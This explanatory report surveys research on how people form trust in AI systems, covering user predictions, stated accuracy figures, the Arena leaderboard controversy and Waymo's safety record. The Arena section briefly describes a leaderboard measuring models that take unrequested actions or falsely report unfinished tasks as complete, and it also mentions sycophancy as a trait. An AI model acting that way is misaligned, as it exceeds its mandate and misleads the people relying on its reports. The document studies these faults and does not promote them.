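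BERT's predictions also suggest that people change their minds about a model more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Getting a simple question about colours right doesn't change what people think of a model's ability to answer chemistry questions, but getting it wrong makes them more likely to revise that opinion.

Some of the resulting expectations were very inaccurate. Participants who saw that Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, had correctly worked out an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. Others saw it keep track of football players as they swapped positions and became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, which it also got wrong.

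The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' performance. A model scores well if people expect it to succeed on the questions it gets right and fail on those it gets wrong. The users become more cautious further down the table. At 50%, a user gives the model any question it seems more likely than not to get right, and at 99%, only questions it seems almost certain to get right.

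| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most, while Alpaca, one of the smallest, went from last place to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence. This is probably because people see a capable model succeed more often and generalize from those successes, so they also expect it to succeed on the questions it will get wrong.

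The reversal is small, however. At the 99% level, nearly all of the score depends on how much people doubt the answers that are wrong. The figures imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 63% chance of being right on the questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions for each model, and BERT simulated the survey participants' expectations. All eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest. The more lasting concern is that a short trial of a model that rarely fails will seldom include a failure.

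### What is hard for people

One rule people use to generalize about AI is that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. The rule works well for judging people. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only 4 times as likely to fail a hard one, so a teacher is right to treat a mistake on an easy problem as stronger evidence that a student is weak.

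Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply the rule to AI when it does not hold, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. People were right about 67% of the time, and a 2023 version of ChatGPT 82%. But ChatGPT failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty.

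Another 911 people then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems and earned small payments for accuracy. Their estimates averaged about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. The overall average was 80%, almost exactly ChatGPT's real accuracy, but people trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

Participants also interpreted ChatGPT's results as they would a student's. After seeing one result, they revised their estimate of how it would do on a different, hard problem. The researchers estimated that success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest. Failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one, even though failing an easy problem did not predict worse performance for this version of ChatGPT than failing a hard one.

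### Sixty tries

People might drop the assumption once they have seen enough results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 60 problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each problem, participants chose a random person or an AI to answer it, then learned whether the answer was correct. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants decided who would answer ten more problems of each kind.

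| Final choice | Expected right answers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| People for grade-school problems, AI for high-school problems | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| People for both | 10.1 |
| AI for grade-school problems, people for high-school problems | 8.9 |

Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others worked with the same AI presented as a black box. Among participants who worked with Morgan, 34% chose AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who worked with the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

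Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the mistake to projection. Someone who ranks people and AI on a single scale of ability, and sees the AI do better on hard problems, will conclude that it also does better on easy ones. In their model, a person who projects completely can never settle on using AI for only one kind of task, however many results they see. Anything that makes an AI seem more human should strengthen projection, so designers have reason to be careful with the human-like features on Siau and Wang's list.

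Luck could also account for many of the mistakes. If a participant sent 15 grade-school problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would do at least as well about 30% of the time, even though it was 12 points worse overall. Luck does not readily explain why Morgan's users made the mistake more than twice as often, but each group had fewer than 60 people. An earlier version with 309 people also found that fewer black-box users chose AI for both sets of problems, but it did not find that more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which set was harder for people, so they labelled the sets clearly in the second version.

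### One ability or several

If people think of an AI as simply clever or not clever, its success in one subject will raise their trust in it on all the others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 203 online workers, who answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and a partner's. The partner was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy in each subject was close to the human partners'.

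Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, compared with 0.8 more for another person. The other participants, who learned their partner's real score after every set, adjusted their expectations quickly over the first few sets and then slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 of a question higher than equally accurate people.

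Participants also expected the AI's scores in different subjects to rise and fall together much more than another person's would, although the actual patterns were similar for the AI and for people. When a weak AI partner did worse than they expected early on, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it. They learned that the AI was better at some subjects than others, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average.

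This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers did not change what people expected on other questions. This may be because a single answer about a television comedy is weak evidence of how a model will do on other questions, while a score out of 12 is a fairly clear sign of how good a partner is. Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest that people see some pairs of abilities, such as mathematics and physics, as more closely related than others. In either case, a user who relies on the average won't know which kinds of case the model gets right, and Jacovi and colleagues consider that knowledge necessary for trusting a model to be correct.

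### Mistakes that no person would make

People who see an AI make a strange mistake may give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matched each question to a stored answer that the website's staff had checked, so its typical error was to give a sound answer to a different question from the one the user had asked.

The 905 participants, all parents or expecting a child, read three real exchanges in which Dewey was helpful, then two in which it was not. For half the participants, the unhelpful answers were understandable misunderstandings, and for the other half they were bizarre. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, an understandable mistake would be advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back, and a bizarre one would be a discussion of baby food brands. Other parents had rated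 both kinds of answer equally useless.

The bizarre mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen bizarre mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, or about 6 people and 15 people.

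Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, so many of those put off by its mistakes probably missed good advice. The mistakes that most reduced their trust were also the least dangerous. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once, but may not notice the error in an answer that is nearly right.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected a similar result but did not find it. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

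Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They may have expected to do worse than the demonstration because they had to write their own instructions, but their bids still fell by only 6 cents, while the value based on the success rate alone fell by 20.

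Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experiment can't rule out a difference of about 3 cents, which is as large as the drop in bids from one error to three. A user needs to learn from a trial which kinds of diagram the tool draws well, and the overall averages don't show whether people bid more for the kinds it had drawn well.

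### Reconciling the two results

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the diagram study, errors on simple tasks lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them, as Dreyfuss and Raux would predict, but did not clearly reduce what people would pay.

Anthis and colleagues suggest a further explanation, that people rely on a tool when they have a clear idea of what it can do, even if its abilities are nothing like a person's. For example, people rely on calculators to multiply huge numbers even though calculators cannot hold a conversation. The pattern in the diagram study was easy to see because all the errors fell at one end of the scale and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. In the mathematics study, people saw a single result before revising their estimate, and parents saw only two of Dewey's errors. With so little evidence,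 they had to judge by what a similar mistake would mean in a person.

This explanation also fits the 60-problem experiment, where participants had plenty of evidence but no obvious pattern, because the AI failed a third of the problems of each kind. If the explanation is right, a trial is most useful when someone has designed it to reveal where the system fails, which few users can do themselves. Anthis and colleagues propose testing the explanation by scattering errors at random or tying them to a feature that people are unlikely to notice.

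People may also have become more familiar with AI since the earlier experiments. By 2026, many may have heard that AI can fail at simple things. In the diagram study, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, while others did not. But this was one of many comparisons the researchers made after seeing the main results, so the finding needs to be replicated.

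### Experience and conversation

Regular use of AI does not seem enough to make people good at predicting it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked 300 people to make nine economic decisions and then predict what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a user. In one decision, they could give away some of 100 tokens, and the recipient would get two for each token given. People gave 29 on average and predicted that the AI would give 33, but it gave 64.

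In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Generous people also expected the AI to be more generous, and people who took risks expected it to take more risks. People who used generative AI more often were no better at predicting its choices. They may have used it mostly for writing or search, which would teach them little about how it handles money.

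*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines what people learn from talking to a chatbot. The 246 participants read the instructions that defined the chatbot's personality, which was either a helpful assistant or a bold character willing to play any role. They rated how strongly it would show six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again.

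The researchers compared these ratings with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each trait, they averaged the activations when the model was showing the trait and when it was showing the opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. If a is the model's activations just before it replies, then

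trait score = (a · v) ÷ |v|²

which measures how far the model's current state points in the direction of the trait.

Ten minutes of conversation made the ratings less accurate by this standard. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. In a second session, participants who also saw a chart of the trait scores gave more accurate ratings after the chat than those who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation. A chart that changed with every message worked better than one based only on the initial instructions.

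People who never saw a chart became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot, and trusted it more, while those who had seen one did not become more confident. Explanations can produce the same false confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

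The benefit of the chart is less certain than it looks, because the researchers judged accuracy by the same scores that the chart displayed. Participants had to combine scores from a whole conversation, so they could not copy one reading, but they had still seen most of the answer. One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The study counted this as a large error because the chatbot's empathy score had been negative throughout, even though its replies read as supportive.

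Karny and colleagues checked that the scores rose and fell with how strongly the model was instructed to show a trait. This is good evidence that the scores track the instructions, but it does not show that they describe a conversation better than the user who took part in it does. A stronger test would compare users' ratings with those of independent readers who had seen the conversations but not the scores.

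## Published accuracy figures and leaderboards

Few people have time to test a system long enough to find where it fails. Developers and outside testers can run the system on hundreds or thousands of cases and publish its score, but users then have to decide how much to trust the score and what it means for the question they want answered.

### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people respond to a model's accuracy figure before and after they see the model at work. Online workers read about real people at speed-dating events, including what each person wanted in a partner and how they had rated their date. The workers predicted whether the person would want to see the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

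In the first experiment, 1,994 workers did this for 40 dates. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in an earlier test. The researchers had built four models and tested each on 500 people, so all four figures were true, but the models made identical predictions for the 40 dates. Halfway through, the workers learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

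In the first half, workers who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more often than the others. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer in the first half, and 1.4% in the second. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, and paying some workers 10 cents for each right answer made no clear difference.

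Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people saw for themselves.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Accuracy seen in the first half | Did the stated figure still matter in the second half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less |
| 2, first part | 757 in both parts | 60% or 90% | 55% | No clear effect |
| 2, second part | | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
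| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

In the third experiment, all participants saw the same predictions in the second half. Those who had seen the model do well in the first half followed it more often, regardless of the accuracy figure they had been given.

Workers saw only 20 cases, and a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 65% or 95% on that many by luck. A test on 500 people is far more precise. But a model may do worse on new cases that differ from those in its test, so it was reasonable for workers to give some weight to the dates they had seen.

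Workers also seem to have compared the model with themselves. In the first experiment, every group followed the model more after the feedback, including those who had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had matched or beaten the model. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to make some predictions themselves before they use a model, which would help them judge whether it is generally better than they are.

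Workers could not tell from the stated figure or the feedback which predictions were wrong, and the experiments measured only how often people followed the model. Following it more often would probably still have raised most workers' scores, as accepting more answers raised Anna's score in the example of 100 answers.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same task but added a confidence score to each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy again affected both trust ratings and how often people followed the model, but confidence had no reliable effect on either. In Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, people did rely on the AI more when its confidence was high. The results may differ because Rechkemmer and Yin compared groups whose models had different levels of confidence, while Zhang and colleagues' participants saw confidence vary from case to case.

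The effect of a poor accuracy figure on trust is less clear. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, a task where random guessing is right half the time. They trusted the model's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. But in Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people told that the model was 60% accurate behaved much like those given no figure. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study of fake reviews, guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust.

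### The same chatbot under different descriptions

Accuracy figures often reach users as part of a sales pitch. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) separated a chatbot's quality from its description. They used three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, and paired each model with every description in its family.

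The 162 participants, all American online workers, first saw a page with the supposed model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw a page describing a better model than the one they would use, and a third saw a page describing a worse one. They then worked with the chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of letters, such as turning PUGT into "Prolific Users Get Tired".

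| Page described | Usefulness and ease of use, before (1 to 5) | Intelligence, before (1 to 7) | Change after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model | 4.21 | 5.46 | Fell |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 | Fell slightly |
| A worse model | 3.96 | 4.79 | Rose |

The ratings moved closer together with use, but a gap remained. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it. Morabito and colleagues attribute the difference from the speed-dating experiments to the kind of task. A person who follows a wrong prediction gets a wrong answer, but a chatbot drafts a message about equally well whatever its user thinks of it.

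The description did affect how people worked in the word game. When they thought they had a better model, the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the chatbot's own wording (similarity scores of 0.32 against 0.17). This task was both the last and the most open-ended, so the study cannot show whether the effect came from the task's position or its open-endedness.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings of a chatbot depend on how it is described rather than how well it performs. One reason they give is that people's sense of whether the chatbot had met their expectations predicted how much their ratings changed, whereas the quality of their work did not. But someone who expects an excellent chatbot and gets one has no reason to change their rating, however good the work is. None of the tests listed in the paper's methods compares people's final ratings across the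 three descriptions. The quality scores were also noisy, because GPT-5 assigned them and agreed only weakly with human judges, about as well as the judges agreed with one another. The study shows that a description shapes first impressions and suggests that the effect outlasts three tasks, but it does not establish that the description matters more than performance.

### Right once and right every time

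Even someone who believes a published score exactly as much as they should may not know what to expect from a single answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and the four questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated two scores:

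single-try accuracy = right answers ÷ all answers

consistency = the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a group, 16 in all, are all right

A model that gets a question right in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but four tries picked at random from the six will all be right only a third of the time.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
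| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five most consistent models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% for consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points for consistency, although refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.

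The top five models' errors clustered on particular questions, which kept their average consistency above the roughly 60% expected if errors had fallen at random. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking a question again may show a user that the answer varies, but it won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

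A model's success on one question also does little to guarantee success on a similar one. Among the 12 most consistent models, most groups of four similar questions with any errors had them in only one question. The type of question was a better guide to errors. Misread images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency was 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but 69.9% on questions about images. A user who knew this could check the model's answers about images more carefully, but its overall score alone would give them no reason to.

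The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these error rates do not apply to everyday use. Sixteen right answers in a row is also a demanding standard. People answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time, and if their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

### Telling people where a model fails

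*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested warnings about the kinds of cases a model gets wrong, like those a model fact sheet might contain. The study recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. One group worked alone, a second had help from a simulated AI that they believed was 90% accurate, and a third had the same help plus a warning whenever a case was of a type the AI did badly on.

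Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases from one group it handled poorly and one of five from another. An AI with these error rates could still be 90% accurate overall if about one case in 13 came from those two groups. In the experiment a third of the cases did, so its actual accuracy was 73%.

The warning's benefit was clearest for two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people working alone. Those who also saw the warning did better than those who saw only the answers, so it helped them reject wrong advice.

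Warnings did not clearly help participants with the reviews that the AI judged badly, which were very short or had more than three exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do once they doubted the AI. Because each review was either genuine or fake, a person could be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of what an AI said if that AI was right only 20% of the time. Few participants seem to have done this.

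Overall, people who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone when judging reviews and birds, but not satellite images, which people working alone already judged correctly about 90% of the time. The warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with giving people the AI and a single accuracy figure. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

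With the warnings, people got better at telling good advice from bad on the woodpeckers, but how much they said they trusted the AI did not measurably change. In the speed-dating experiments, a single figure changed people's trust but gave them no way to tell which advice was good.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

People choosing a chatbot often look at a leaderboard, and the best known is Arena. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later named LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names should remove much of the effect that Morabito and colleagues found, although some visitors may recognise a model by its style.

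A simple count of wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. On Arena's scale, if we leave out ties,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of votes against the lower-ranked model. Voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer more than a third of the time, so even a clear lead is a weak guide to which model will handle a particular request better. Voters also choose the answer they prefer, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may prefer a wrong one.

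### Private tests before release

The method assumes that the votes behind a published score are a fair sample of how the model performs. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could break this assumption by choosing which results became public. The paper's data covered 2 million votes and 243 models. The researchers found that companies had entered unreleased versions of their models under false names, and that Arena did not require them to publish the scores. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no such versions from academic laboratories.

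When a company tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that version may have won because it is better or because it was lucky with its voters. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

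Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena also wrote that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed.

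The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, argues that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose for the simulated scores. Arena estimates from real votes that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and it expects even this gain to disappear as new votes come in after release.

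Arena's estimate is much more plausible as the effect of luck alone. Eleven points would raise a model's share of the vote against an equal opponent from 50% to less than 52%. The gain could be larger when there are fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, and at that level the luckiest of 27 identical versions would typically score about 20 points too high. That is far below 100, but it would be enough to pass several models where scores are close together.

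Arena does not regard the other kind of gain as a problem, because it considers helping developers find their best version part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a good defence if the version that wins votes also serves users best, and if users can get it. Neither condition was assured with Llama 4. Arena said in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version to the site. Anyone who had chosen Llama 4 for its original rank would have been trusting a different model's score.

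Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received most of the data. Models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 40% of all contests, which gave these companies many examples of what voters ask. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions that resemble those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result may not hold for real votes.

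Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's contributors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. The paper recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Arena agreed only to show which models it had retired and to mark some scores as "provisional". That label would apply to a released model until 2,000 new votes had come in, if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the hidden scores, because publishing them would help outsiders judge how well a company's models were doing.

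### Arena as a business

Arena has since become a large company. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations, based on its visitors' votes, to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

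Arena therefore earns money from some of the developers whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, although there is no evidence that payments have changed a ranking. One safeguard is letting anyone audit the leaderboard. Arena, then called LMArena, stated in its policy that it had published its ranking code and released data from the site for this purpose. Singh and colleagues relied partly on such data, but outsiders cannot use it to check scores that Arena never publishes.

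Arena introduced a leaderboard for what it calls alignment alongside the new funding. It measures how often models take actions that nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Separate scores for these faults could be more useful than a general ranking, because someone who knows that a model often reports unfinished work as complete can check for that.

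## Robotaxis tested on public roads

Since 2021, companies that run driverless taxis in the United States have had to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. Chatbot developers, by contrast, can keep some of their test results private. The largest robotaxi operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its record is long enough to check whether public trust has changed with it.

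### The crash record

The main peer-reviewed comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and calculated human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same areas. Busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so they weighted each district by how much Waymo drove there.

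They also counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so the second rate is the fair comparison.

Waymo updates the comparison on its website. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million miles.

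| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures in the first row imply only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of three, the long-run average could be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and leaves a case out of the serious category if it can't get the report in time, so the true count could be slightly higher.

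Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A careful driver therefore can't conclude that a Waymo is 95% less likely than they are to cause a serious crash.

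Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report much worse damage. The IIHS researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles between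 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

This overall figure combines very different results from each city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. But its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own estimate. Two groups using different methods have therefore found that Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to compare deaths. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only a handful over the total distance Waymo has driven.

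### Failures that the crash rates miss

Waymo's published comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where Waymo has driven much less, and it includes almost no driving in snow. It also counts only crashes, so traffic violations that don't lead to a crash don't affect the figures. Most of Waymo's recent trouble with regulators involves things the comparison leaves out or barely covers.

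| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | NHTSA begins investigating robotaxis that pass stopped school buses |
| December 2025 | Waymo recalls over 3,000 vehicles because of the school-bus fault |
| January 2026 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a Waymo hits a child near a school in Santa Monica |
| May 2026 | Waymo issues a recall over flooded roads |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls thousands of vehicles after some enter freeway construction zones |
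| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the school-bus remedy worked |
| 11 November 2026 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| Late November 2026 | Waymo issues recalls over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals |

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, notes that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and had asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In one incident, the car set off while a student was crossing the street.

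Waymo reported that every affected car had the new software by mid-November 2025. But most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The freeway faults also came back after a recall. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that cars had driven past signs closing a ramp. After that recall, Waymo had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November alone, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In another case, a robotaxi tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

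California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt near the construction site and that no collision had occurred there (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then stopped using freeways in all its markets. It had already halted freeway rides in California once before in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

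A car can have these failures and still have a low crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) finds the largest improvement over human drivers at junctions, but a car that is very good at avoiding collisions there can still be bad at recognising a closed lane. If trust concerns a particular "contract", as Jacovi and colleagues propose, then Waymo's record gives passengers good grounds to trust it on city streets but road workers little reason to trust it in a construction zone.

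### Public confidence since 2023

The market research company J.D. Power publishes an index of Americans' confidence in self-driving vehicles, from 0 to 100. The index combines answers to questions about seven subjects, including riding in them, sharing the road with them and buying one. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) is based on an online survey of 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026.

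| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence index | 37 | 39 | 39 |
| Correctly identified full automation | | 43% | 58% |

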